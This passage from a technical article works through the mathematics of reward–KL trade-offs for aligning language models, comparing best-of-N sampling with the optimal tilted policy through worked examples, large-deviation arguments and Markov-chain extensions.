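Averaging over the tilted policy's responses gives E_τ[r] = λ KL(τ‖p) + λ log Z. Averaging over the reference model's responses gives E_p[r] = −λ KL(p‖τ) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

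gain = λ [ KL(τ‖p) + KL(p‖τ) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-outcome example at λ = 1, the divergences in the two directions are 0.221 and 0.211 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.432.

This formula requires the aligned model's probabilities, which are not available before alignment. The other identity needs only the reference model. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, the factor by which tilting multiplies the probability of y. Its average under the reference model is 1, and the tilted policy's expected reward is E_p[r w], so

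gain = E_p[r w] − E_p[r] E_p[w] = Cov_p(r, w).

In the same example, the factors for the three outputs are 2.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and their covariance with the rewards is again 0.432. The sample-based estimate of the frontier uses this identity, which also holds when we tilt by one reward and measure the gain in another. For a weak tilt, the factor w is approximately 1 + α(r − μ), so the covariance is approximately α times the variance of the reward, which is the first term of the small-budget expansion.

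Both identities hold for any reward whose tilted policy exists and has a finite expected reward. They need no sub-Gaussian condition, and they give the exact gain, while Mroueh's theorem gives only a bound. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their result "disproves" the square-root scaling that earlier researchers had observed, and that no policy can achieve the earlier bound.

The Gaussian reward is a counterexample to both statements. Tilting shifts the bell curve by g without changing its width, so the divergence is g²/(2σ²) in both directions and the Jeffreys divergence is 2 KL. The price at that point is λ = σ²/g = σ/√(2 KL). Multiplying the two gives

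λ × 2 KL = σ √(2 KL),

which is the square-root law again, with the optimal policy exactly on the ceiling at every budget. The identity appears to replace the square root with something linear in divergence only if one treats λ as a constant, but λ falls as the budget grows. At small budgets the same thing happens for every reward with a finite moment generating function near zero, because the two directions of the divergence agree to leading order and λ is close to √(Var/(2 KL)).

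The identity shows that the gain does not follow a square-root law for every reward at every budget. For the exponential reward, the Jeffreys divergence is g²/(1 + g) and λ is (1 + g)/g, which stays above 1, so the gain always exceeds the divergence. For the reward of +1 or −1, KL(p‖τ) grows without limit as the budget approaches log 2, while λ falls to zero and the product of the two approaches 1.

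## What best-of-N does to the distribution

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, while the tilted policy depends on their size. Best-of-N can therefore fall below the reward–KL frontier, and calculating the gap requires the exact distribution of the responses it returns.

### The largest of N uniform numbers

Beirami and colleagues derive this distribution by placing all possible responses end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, in order of increasing reward. Each response takes up a segment as long as its probability under the reference model. They assume that no two responses have the same reward, so there is only one such order. Picking a random point on the interval and returning the response whose segment contains it is the same as sampling from the reference model. Best-of-N picks N random points and returns the response under the rightmost one. All N points fall to the left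 of t with probability t^N, so if the segment of response y runs from a to b,

π_N(y) = b^N − a^N.

In the three-outcome example, the segments in order of increasing reward run from 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1. Best-of-2 returns the corresponding outputs with probabilities 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. Its expected reward is 1.026 and its divergence from the reference model is 0.156 nats. The tilted policy with the same divergence has an expected reward of 1.066, so best-of-2 gains 0.321 over the reference model, out of a possible 0.361.

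When every response is very unlikely, the segments shrink to points. Each response then has a quantile u, the share of the reference model's output that scores lower. u is uniform under the reference model and has density N u^(N−1) under best-of-N. Best-of-16 makes the very best responses 16 times as likely and a median response about 2,000 times less likely. No response can become more than N times as likely, because N draws give it only N chances to appear.

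The KL divergence is the average of the log of this density:

KL = log N + (N−1) E[log u] = log N − (N−1)/N,

since log u has an average of −1/N under best-of-N. The 2022 post from OpenAI compares the result with a naive guess of log N, the divergence of a filter that keeps only the top 1/N of the distribution. Best-of-N changes the distribution less than this filter because all N draws sometimes miss the top 1/N. At N = 16 this happens 36% of the time. For large N, the divergence is close to log N − 1, so each doubling of the number of samples adds about 0.69 nats.

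The win rate is the average of u, which is N/(N+1). The same result follows without an integral if we compare the N draws of best-of-N with one extra draw from the reference model. Each of the N+1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the extra draw wins with probability 1/(N+1). This win rate uses the same reward that selected the response. For best-of-64 it is 98.5%, whereas human judges preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers 68% of the time.

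### The KL formula as an upper bound

If some responses have appreciable probability, the formula overstates the divergence. The rightmost of N points tends to fall towards the right end of its segment, but every point in a segment returns the same response. The formula includes this shift in the divergence even though it doesn't affect the output. Beirami and colleagues show that the excess is a sum of KL divergences, one per segment and each weighted by b^N − a^N, so it cannot be negative. They write that earlier derivations implicitly assumed that every response is very unlikely, although OpenAI's post does limit the formula to distributions without point masses.

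Mroueh proves the same bound using the data-processing inequality, the fact that applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between their distributions. Mroueh also shows that the bound holds with equality when no two responses have the same reward and the reward's distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing.

In the two-response example with equal probabilities, best-of-N returns the bad response with probability 2^−N. The exact divergence is

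KL = log 2 − h(2^−N), where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x).

| N | Probability of the good response | True KL in nats | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.9961 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | almost 1 | 0.693 | 3.175 |

The true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit.

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence from both sides. Let δ′ be the probability of the reference model's most likely response. Then

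gap ≤ 2N(N−1) Σ p(y)² ≤ 2N(N−1) δ′.

The sum is the probability that two independent draws coincide, so the middle expression is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the N draws. For the two-response example at N = 16, the bound is 240 nats, which is too large to be useful. The bound can also be very loose for larger sets of responses. With a hundred equally likely responses and N = 16, it is 4.8 nats, which is more than the formula's own value, while the actual gap is about 0.001 nats. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 nats at N = 16 only if no response has a probability above about 1 in 48,000.

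The lower bound counts only the excess from the best response. Let ε be that response's reference probability and q = (1−ε)^N the chance of never drawing it. Then

gap ≥ (1−q) [ log( Nε/(1−q) ) − (N−1)/N ] − (N−1) q log(1−ε).

The bound for the two-response example at N = 16 is 1.142 nats, which matches the true gap to three decimals. When Nε is large, the bound is close to log(Nε) − 1, so the formula is badly wrong once N far exceeds 1/ε.

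The formula can also fail much earlier. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five responses, in which the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. Best-of-100 almost always returns the second-best response, which makes up a quarter of the reference model's output. The divergence is 1.41 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.62. Best-of-N often returns the best response only when N reaches the thousands, and the divergence then rises towards its maximum of 9.21 nats.

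The same problem occurs with real prompts that have short answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, using the log probability of a response as the reward. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", which have few likely answers, the formula was already loose when N was about 20.

The formula can be inaccurate even when responses are long and varied, because many of them may have the same reward. Suppose a model writes programs that a checker marks as pass or fail, and half of them pass. Even if each program is extremely unlikely, best-of-N with random tie-breaking changes only the proportion that pass, so the divergence is again at most log 2. The bound in terms of δ′ does not apply here because it assumes distinct rewards. Mroueh's proof covers ties, provided that selection does not change the relative probabilities of responses with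 the same reward.

To measure the divergence in practice, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the reference probability of the response that best-of-N returned. Writing ε for that probability, the estimate is

(1−ε)^N [ log N + (N−1) log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N ] + (1 − (1−ε)^N) log( (1 − (1−ε)^N)/ε ).

This estimate treats the returned response as the best one and spreads the remaining probability over infinitely many unlikely responses. For the two-response example at N = 16, it gives the correct value, 0.693 nats. It is never negative and never exceeds the old formula. If ε is the probability of the best response, the expression is a proven upper bound on the divergence. If ε is instead the probability of the returned response, Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the expression is an upper bound on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.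 Single estimates can vary widely when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some runs, so averaging over several runs helps.

OpenAI's post also gives an efficient way to estimate the expected reward. The estimator takes one batch of scored samples and averages the best score over every possible subset of size N. For example, with three samples and N = 2, the highest score is the best in two of the three possible pairs and the middle score is the best in the other, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the lowest score has no weight. The same batch can be used for every N up to the batch size.

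Published comparisons that use the old formula overstate best-of-N's divergence, so its true trade-off is at least as good as those plots show. The formula is an upper bound, which is enough for proofs that only need to limit the divergence, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar use it this way.

### Sixteen samples against the optimum

For rewards without ties, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.835 nats whatever the reward's distribution, but its expected reward depends on that distribution. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, by numerical integration. For an exponential reward with mean 1, the largest averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16 = 3.381, a gain of 2.381 over a single draw. The table compares these gains with the frontiers derived earlier. The third row gives the win rate, and the last uses a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability.

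| Quantity | True KL in nats | Best-of-16 | Optimum at the same KL | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, Gaussian reward | 1.835 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| Gain, exponential reward | 1.835 | 2.38 | 3.29 | 72% |
| Win rate | 1.835 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | over 99.9% |
| Gain, two-valued reward | 0.693 | 0.99997 | 0.99997 | 100% |

With a two-valued reward, best-of-N is exactly optimal at every N. Best-of-N and tilting both change only the probability of success, so they give the same policy whenever their success rates agree. For best-of-16, the formula gives a divergence of 1.835 nats, but the true value is 0.693, so using the formula would make best-of-16 appear to diverge by over a nat more than necessary.

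With the exponential reward, best-of-N falls short because it cannot make any response more than N times as likely. At 1.835 nats, the tilted policy makes a response that scores 10 about 500 times as likely, while best-of-16 makes it at most 16 times as likely. The relative shortfall shrinks slowly as N grows. At N = 1,000, best-of-N achieves 94% of the possible gain for the Gaussian reward and 80% for the exponential.

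Best-of-N is optimal at every N, even without ties, when the reward is log u, where u is the response's quantile. Tilting then multiplies the reference density by exp(α log u) = u^α, and α = N − 1 gives exactly the best-of-N distribution. Best-of-N therefore does well when the reward is close to a linear function of log u over the responses it usually returns. These responses mostly have quantiles near 1, where log u is close to u − 1. This explains the near-perfect result for the win rate, whose reward is u. The exponential reward, −log(1−u), rises ever more steeply as u approaches 1, and the Gaussian reward rises less steeply than the exponential one.

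*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which best-of-N stays visibly below the frontier until N is about 50. The example has three outputs with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-16 returns the middle output 43% of the time and the best one 56% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.530 at a divergence of 1.64 nats. The tilted policy with the same divergence returns the best output 73% of the time and the middle one only 10%, for an expected reward of 0.618. Best-of-N moves much of the worst output's probability to the middle one because the middle one ranks higher, although the difference in reward is small.

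The paper's remedy is to choose among the N draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ), instead of always taking the best. This soft best-of-N approaches the tilted policy as N grows with λ fixed. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-N is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. This bound is below 0.09 nats with 16 samples at λ = 0.5, but reaching 0.1 nats at λ = 0.2 takes about 366 samples. The paper concludes that no such guarantee is possible in general for ordinary best-of-N at a fixed N.

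Mroueh does give a bound for ordinary best-of-N at finite N. For rewards between −M and M and a budget Δ = log N, the divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy is at most

√(2π) (M/λ) (exp(2M/λ) − 1) exp(−Δ/2).

The bound does not establish that the two policies converge as N grows, even though its last factor shrinks. The tilted policy's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 2M/λ, so 2M/λ must be at least Δ. The bound is therefore at least 13 nats at N = 16, and it grows with N.

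Whether best-of-N is nearly optimal thus depends on the distribution of the reward. Yang and colleagues' equivalence result for long sequences relies on the reward being distributed as a sum over many independent tokens.

### Optimality in win rate

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares methods by win rate because people's preferences between pairs of responses show only which response is better, not by how much. Unlike expected reward, win rate depends only on how responses are ranked.

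A policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence is the tilted policy for the reward u. Its density is proportional to exp(cu), and

win rate = ((c−1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1)),  KL = c × win rate − log((e^c − 1)/c).

Solving the second equation for c at the divergence of best-of-N gives the best possible win rate.

| N | KL in nats | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate | Difference in percentage points |
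|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.6667 | 0.6759 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.8000 | 0.8040 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.8889 | 0.8897 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | 0.01 |

The difference is largest at N = 2 and always below one percentage point, so Gui and colleagues call best-of-N "essentially optimal". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to the optimum by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. It finds that this variant needs at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted policy. Since the variant also selects by rank alone, that figure cannot hold for every scale of reward.

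Beirami and colleagues analyse a method that keeps sampling until a response scores above a threshold. At a divergence of 1.835 nats, its win rate is 0.920, compared with 0.941 for best-of-16. But it needs only 6.3 samples on average, so it may be the better choice when computation matters more than divergence.

Gui and colleagues assume that each response has its own reward and that the rewards are continuous. They argue that the second assumption is mild because a language model has so many possible responses, and they prove that the errors in win rate and divergence shrink to zero as the probability of the most likely response does. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives optimal policies for win-rate rewards under a similar assumption. It notes that the continuous solution is only approximate when the reward is the share of test cases a program passes, because that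 share takes few values and often ties.

The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Gui and colleagues count a tie as a win, which makes N/(N+1) a lower bound on the win rate of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues count it as half a win, which makes N/(N+1) an upper bound. In the two-response example, as N grows, the win rate approaches 1 if a tie counts as a win and 0.75 if it counts as half a win.

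However, best-of-N can still be nearly optimal in a small discrete model. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-2 changes these to 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19, and its win rate, with ties counted as half, is 0.626. The policy with the highest win rate at the same divergence has noticeably different probabilities, about 0.12, 0.65 and 0.24, but its win rate is only slightly higher, at 0.632.

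Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, because narrow and large wins count the same. With the exponential reward, best-of-16 achieves over 99.9% of the possible gain in win rate but only 72% of the possible gain in reward.

The choice of measure also affects how a policy should divide its divergence among prompts. Without ties, best-of-16 uses 1.835 nats on every prompt, even one where all responses score nearly the same. This equal division suits the win rate, because the frontier is the same for every prompt, but it can give a lower average reward than an unequal division. Suppose two equally common prompts have Gaussian rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Best-of-16 raises the average reward by 3.53. The optimal policy with the same average divergence uses 0.37 nats on the first prompt and 3.30 on the second, and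 raises the average reward by 4.28.

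## Independent tokens and additive reward

In the model of Yang and colleagues, a response has m tokens, and the reference model draws each token independently from the same distribution p over K possible tokens. Each token k has a positive probability and a fixed score r(k), and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores. The scores are bounded because K is finite.

The three-outcome example now describes a single token. Its outcomes, from highest score to lowest, are top (probability 0.2), middle (0.5) and bottom (0.3). The reward per token has an average of 0.705 and a variance of 0.385, so the reward of a 500-token response has an average of 352 and a variance of 193.

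### One tilt for every token

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and the exponential turns the sum of scores into a product as well. The tilted policy for the whole response therefore factorises:

τ(y) = Π p(yᵢ) exp(α r(yᵢ)) / Z(α),

where Z(α) is now the normalising constant for a single token. The optimal policy is again memoryless. It draws each token independently from the tilted token distribution, written τ_δ below, whose divergence from p is δ nats. Divergence and expected reward both add up over tokens, so a total budget of Δ = mδ requires the same tilt strength α at every length.

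At a divergence of 0.11 nats per token, each token gains 0.302 in reward, the figure found earlier for a single outcome. A 100-token response can therefore gain 30.2 at a divergence of 11 nats, and a 500-token response can gain 151 at 55 nats. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* concludes that anyone who knows p and r can reach the same frontier by tilting token by token as by tilting whole responses.

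### Best-of-N makes tokens dependent

Best-of-N selects whole responses, which makes the tokens within a response dependent on each other. Yang and colleagues show this with two-token responses and N = 2, breaking ties at random. Each probability in the table is for one particular order of the two tokens, and the last column is the product of the two tokens' marginal probabilities under best-of-2.

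| Two tokens | Reference model | Best-of-2 | If tokens were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, top | 0.040 | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| top, middle | 0.100 | 0.172 | 0.168 |
| top, bottom | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.055 |
| middle, middle | 0.250 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| middle, bottom | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| bottom, bottom | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.027 |

Best-of-2 returns two top tokens with probability 49/625, or 0.078. Each position holds a top token with probability 209/625, or 0.334, so the probability of two top tokens would be 0.112 if the positions were independent. The actual probability is lower because a response with one top token usually wins whatever its other token is, so selection does little to improve the other token. The second token is top only 23% of the time when the first is top, compared with 51% when the first is bottom, because a response with a bottom first token needs a good second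 token to win.

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N still gives every reordering of a response the same probability if it breaks ties at random. The share of each token in the response is therefore enough to describe what best-of-N returns.

### Token frequencies and Sanov's theorem

Information theorists call these shares the type of a sequence. A ten-token response with four top, two bottom and four middle tokens has the type (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The type determines the response's reward, because the reward per token is the average of the token scores, weighted by these shares.

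There are far fewer types than sequences. With three possible tokens, there are about 5 × 10^47 different responses of length 100 but only 5,151 types. *Sanov's Theorem*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Weissman, Diamandis and colleagues, 2018), gives a general bound of (m+1)^(K−1) types, which is polynomial in m, whereas the number of sequences grows exponentially.

The probability of a type f follows from two facts. Each sequence of type f has probability exp(−m[H(f) + KL(f‖p)]) under the reference model, where H(f) = −Σ f(k) log f(k) is the entropy. There are about exp(m H(f)) such sequences. In the product the entropy cancels, and

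P(type is f) ≈ exp(−m KL(f‖p)).

The approximation holds on an exponential scale, meaning the logarithms of the two sides, divided by m, approach each other as m grows. The true probability can still be many times smaller than the formula gives. The values below are for the type (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), whose divergence from p is 0.107 nats.

| Tokens m | Probability of the type | exp(−m KL) | Minus log probability, per token |
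|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.34 | 0.356 |
| 100 | 2.0 × 10^−7 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 0.154 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^−50 | 4 × 10^−47 | 0.114 |

Sanov's theorem extends the formula from one type to a set of types. The probability that a sequence's type falls in the set is at least the probability of the set's most likely type, and at most that probability times the number of types. Since the number of types grows only polynomially, the exponent is determined by the most likely type, which has the smallest divergence from p. In Weissman and colleagues' example of a fair coin, the exponent for at least 75% heads is 0.131 nats per toss, the divergence of a coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time from a fair one.

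For rewards, the relevant set contains all types with an average score of at least s. Let D(s) be the smallest KL(f‖p) in that set. For s above the reference average,

P(reward per token ≥ s) ≈ exp(−m D(s)).

Finding D(s) means minimising divergence for a given reward; in the example, D(1.007) = 0.11 nats per token. A tilted distribution solves both this problem and the reverse one, maximising reward for a given divergence. The minimum divergence per token that the reward–KL frontier gives for a reward therefore equals the exponential rate at which the reference model's probability of reaching that reward by chance declines with length.

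### Why exp(mδ) samples are needed

Draw N = exp(mδ) responses from the reference model. The expected number with a reward per token of at least s is about

exp(mδ) × exp(−m D(s)) = exp(m[δ − D(s)]).

If D(s) is below δ, the expected number of draws that reach s grows exponentially with length, so at least one draw almost certainly reaches it. If D(s) is above δ, the expected number shrinks towards zero, and almost certainly no draw reaches s. The best reward per token therefore converges to the value s* where D(s*) = δ, which is also the expected reward per token of the optimal policy with the same budget.

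Many types have reward s*, but the tilted distribution τ_δ is the only one of them whose divergence is as low as δ. Nearly all draws that reach s* therefore have token frequencies close to τ_δ, and best-of-N almost always returns one of these. In the example, a response with 56% top tokens, 44% bottom tokens and no middle ones also has a reward of 1.007 per token, but its type has a divergence of 0.75 nats. The expected number of such responses among 60,000 draws of 100 tokens each is below 10^−27.

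Yang and colleagues turn this argument into a proof that the type of the best-of-N response converges to τ_δ. One line of the proof is wrong, but the result still holds. For types whose reward would require more than δ nats per token, they give an exponentially shrinking upper bound on the probability that all other draws score lower. That probability approaches one, because such high rewards almost never appear among N draws. The proof does not need this bound, since the probability that any draw has such a type is already exponentially small.

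From the convergence of types they derive the equality of expected rewards:

lim (1/m) E[reward of best-of-N] = lim (1/m) E[reward of the optimal policy] = s*.

Yang and colleagues take the family of tilted distributions and the method of proof from *Mismatched Guesswork* (2019), which studies a different problem. It analyses how many guesses it takes to find a random string when the guesser ranks strings by the wrong probabilities.

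### How often the reward is atypical

A large deviation principle describes the probability that an average over a long sequence stays away from its usual value. Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues gives one for the reward of the optimal policy. The probability that a response of m tokens earns about s per token falls as exp(−m J(s)), where

J(s) = KL(τ_s‖τ_δ)

and τ_s is the tilted token distribution whose average score is s. If δ is zero, the optimal policy is the reference model, and J(s) equals D(s) for rewards above the average.

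In the example with δ = 0.11, the reference model's average reward is 0.705 per token. The tilted distribution with that average is p itself, so the chance that an aligned response earns no more than this per token decays exponentially with length, at a rate of KL(p‖τ_δ) = 0.104 nats per token. For 100 tokens, the exponential factor is about 3 in 100,000. Almost every aligned response of that length therefore earns more per token than the reference average, even though each token's probabilities have changed only moderately.

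Yang and colleagues also derive the growth rate of the average of exp(ρ × reward), which depends heavily on rare high rewards. They express this rate in terms of the Rényi cross-entropy, a one-parameter generalisation of cross-entropy. Because the tokens are independent, the average is exactly (Z(α+ρ)/Z(α))^m at every length.

They conjecture that best-of-N obeys a large deviation principle with the same rate function J. The formulas above contradict this for any positive δ. Best-of-N returns a reward per token below s only if all N draws fall below s. For s below s*, this has probability roughly exp(−exp(m[δ − D(s)])), which decays faster than any exponential in m.

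Unusually high rewards are also rarer under best-of-N than under the optimal policy. For s above s*, their probability under best-of-N falls as exp(−m[D(s) − δ]), where D(s) − δ exceeds the optimal policy's exponent J(s) by α(s − s*). For a reward of 1.137 per token in the example, the exponent per token is 0.111 for best-of-N and 0.019 for the optimal policy. At 500 tokens, the exponential factors are about 10^−24 and 10^−4. The typical reward per token is the same under both policies, but the reward varies much less around it under best-of-N.

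### What Theorem 2 proves

Yang and colleagues' main result, Theorem 2, compares the distributions themselves. With π_N for best-of-N, τ for the optimal policy over whole responses and N = exp(mδ),

lim (1/m) KL(π_N‖τ) = 0.

They derive it from the equality of expected rewards and their Lemma 2, which turns a small gap in reward into a small divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar, who prove the same limit for tokens with memory, give a more direct argument. It starts from the identity behind that lemma, which for independent tokens reads

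KL(π_N‖τ) = KL(π_N‖p) − α E[reward of best-of-N] + m log Z(α).

The divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N = mδ. Dividing by m and letting m grow, the right side is at most

δ − α s* + log Z(α),

which is zero, because δ = α s* − log Z(α) for the tilted token distribution. A divergence is never negative, so the limit is zero.

The theorem concerns the divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies could shrink, stay constant or grow more slowly than m. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that KL(π_N‖τ) is "vanishingly small", without dividing by m. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites the result as showing that the policies are asymptotically close, without mentioning the division or the exponential growth of N.

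In fact the undivided divergence grows. Under the optimal policy, the total reward is a sum of m independent scores, so its standard deviation is proportional to √m. In the example it is about 15 at 500 tokens. The total reward of best-of-N is the largest of a huge number of draws, and its standard deviation stays near 2 at any large m. Concentrating the reward in a band narrower by a factor of about √m takes about ½ log m nats. In the example, the standard approximation for the largest of many draws gives

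KL(π_N‖τ) ≈ ½ log m − 1.4 for large m.

This grows without limit, but its ratio to m tends to zero, as Theorem 2 requires. None of the papers contains this estimate or the following comparison at 0.11 nats per token. The gains and divergences in the comparison are approximate.

| Tokens m | Samples N | Largest possible gain | Best-of-N gain | Share | KL(π_N‖τ) | KL divided by m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
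| 10 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 56% | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 30.2 | 27.5 | 91% | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 8 × 10^23 | 151.2 | 147.3 | 97% | 1.7 | 0.003 |

The top row is the case that Yang and colleagues plot on their triangle of distributions, with m = 10 and N = exp(1.1) ≈ 3. They plot the average token frequencies of best-of-N and describe the point as "remarkably close" to the optimal policy. The calculated average frequencies, in the order top, bottom, middle, are about (0.30, 0.21, 0.49) for best-of-3, compared with (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) for the reference model and (0.39, 0.16, 0.45) for the optimal policy. Best-of-3 has therefore moved only a little more than halfway from the reference model to the optimal policy.

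Most of the shortfall arises because best-of-3 uses at most log 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 nats of the 1.1-nat budget. It achieves about 90% of the gain of the optimal policy at 0.43 nats. Matching the expected reward of the optimal policy at 1.1 nats would take about nine samples. When N is large, setting N = exp(mδ) leaves almost one nat unused, which matters far less in a budget of 55 nats than in a budget of one.

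The theorem also needs a tighter limit on δ than the log(1/ζ) that Yang and colleagues state, where ζ is a number below every token's probability. Once δ reaches the KL ceiling for a single token, 1.609 nats in the example, the optimal policy repeats the top token and gives every other response probability zero. Best-of-N can still return other responses, so KL(π_N‖τ) is infinite.

### The number of samples for long responses

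At 0.11 nats per token, a 500-token response requires nearly 10^24 samples, which would take about 24 million years to draw at a billion responses per second. The equivalence therefore describes best-of-N with a number of samples that nobody can draw, except when responses are short or the per-token budget is very small.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion for token scores between 0 and 1, but uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to deviate from its mean. The probability that at least one of N responses of m tokens exceeds the mean score by ε per token is at most N exp(−2mε²). To make such a gain likely, N must therefore be at least on the order of exp(2mε²). The exponent is proportional to ε², so halving the gain per token divides the exponent by four.

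Selecting each token separately avoids the need for exponentially many samples. Suppose the model draws two candidates for every token and keeps the one with the higher score. In the example, this gains 0.321 per token, or 161 over 500 tokens, with 1,000 token draws. Best-of-N on whole responses would need more than 10^26 responses for the same gain.

The divergence is 78 nats, compared with about 62 for the optimal policy at the same reward, and this inefficiency remains at every length. The method also needs a score for every candidate token. According to the paper, this can take a prohibitive amount of compute with a large reward model, and many rewards make sense only for a finished response.

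Bringing the undivided divergence close to zero can take more samples still. Soft best-of-N comes with a guarantee of this kind. Applied to whole responses, the paper's general bound on the divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-N becomes

log(1 + (ρ^m − 1)/N), with ρ = Z(2α)/Z(α)².

In the example, ρ is 1.247, and N must be about 36 billion to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats at 100 tokens. The paper's theorem for token sequences subtracts the 1 before raising to the power m instead of after, so its bound is much too small.

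### A fixed number of samples

In practice, people choose N to suit their computing budget and do not increase it exponentially with response length. With N fixed, the total divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N−1)/N, so the divergence per token falls as responses get longer.

The central limit theorem gives the reward in this regime. The total reward of a long response under the reference model is nearly Gaussian, with standard deviation √(m·Var), where Var is the variance of one token's score. The gain is therefore approximately

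e_N √(m·Var),

where e_N is the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. For N = 16 it is 1.766. At 500 tokens the standard deviation in the example is √(500 × 0.385) = 13.9, and the gain is 24.5 in total, or 0.049 per token. This calculation does not come from any of the papers. Other lengths give the following.

| Tokens m | Total gain of best-of-16 | Gain per token | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
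| 125 | 12.3 | 0.098 | 0.0147 |
| 500 | 24.5 | 0.049 | 0.0037 |
| 2,000 | 49.0 | 0.025 | 0.0009 |

When a response is four times as long, the total gain doubles and the gain per token halves. The text changes only slightly. At 500 tokens, best-of-16 returns about 114 top tokens on average, compared with 100 from the reference model. Whether this is a large improvement depends on how the reward is used. The gain is 1.77 standard deviations of the reference model's reward at every length, but if quality depends on the average score per token, the benefit of 16 samples shrinks toward zero as responses get longer.

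Longer responses do not bring best-of-16 to the frontier either. As the total reward becomes Gaussian, best-of-16's share of the possible gain settles at 92%, the value found earlier for a Gaussian reward. Its divergence from the optimal policy with the same KL settles at about 0.29 nats, while the reference model's divergence from that policy stays at about 1.84 nats. Both tend to zero when divided by m, so for fixed N, divergence per token cannot distinguish a nearly optimal policy from one that has not been aligned. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on methods that approximate the tilted policy by sampling, cautions that best-of-N need not approximate it in finite regimes.

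## Dependent tokens and short outputs

Balasundaram and Rameshwar replace the memoryless model with a Markov chain so that each token can depend on the ones before it. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. A state can be one token or the last few tokens, so the chain covers any model that predicts from a fixed number of preceding tokens. The reward adds up a score r(a, b) for each step from state a to state b.

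The chain must be able to reach every state from every other and must not cycle with a fixed period. A response is a first state drawn from the chain's long-run distribution, followed by m more steps.

### The tilted transition matrix

Let P(a, b) be the reference model's probability of a step from a to b, and define

G(a, b) = P(a, b) exp(α r(a, b)).

Under the tilted policy, the probability of a response is proportional to the probability of its first state times the product of the G entries for its steps. The rows of G do not add up to one, so its entries are not transition probabilities. Dividing each row by its total would produce a valid chain, but not the optimal one, because it would weight each step by its own reward without including the later rewards that the new state makes likely.

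To include them, let h_t(b) be the reference model's average of exp(α × remaining reward) when it is in state b after t steps. At the end no reward remains, so h_m(b) = 1. The earlier values follow by working backwards:

h_{t−1}(a) = Σ_b G(a, b) h_t(b).

At step t, the optimal policy moves from a to b with probability

G(a, b) h_t(b) / h_{t−1}(a).

The optimal policy is therefore also a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities depend on how many steps are left.

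Far from the end, this dependence disappears. Each step backwards multiplies the vector h by the matrix G. After many multiplications, h settles into fixed proportions and grows by the same factor at every step. The factor is the leading eigenvalue of G, written g(α) below, and the proportions are its eigenvector h. As *Large deviations conditioned on large deviations I* (2018) explains for general Markov chains, the Perron–Frobenius theorem ensures that this eigenvalue is positive and unique and that the eigenvector has only positive entries. The transition probabilities settle to

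G(a, b) h(b) / ( g(α) h(a) ).

For long responses, g(α) takes the place of the single-token normalising constant Z(α):

reward per step = d log g / dα,  KL per step = α × reward per step − log g.

If the tokens are independent and each has its own score, every row of G is the same and g equals Z.

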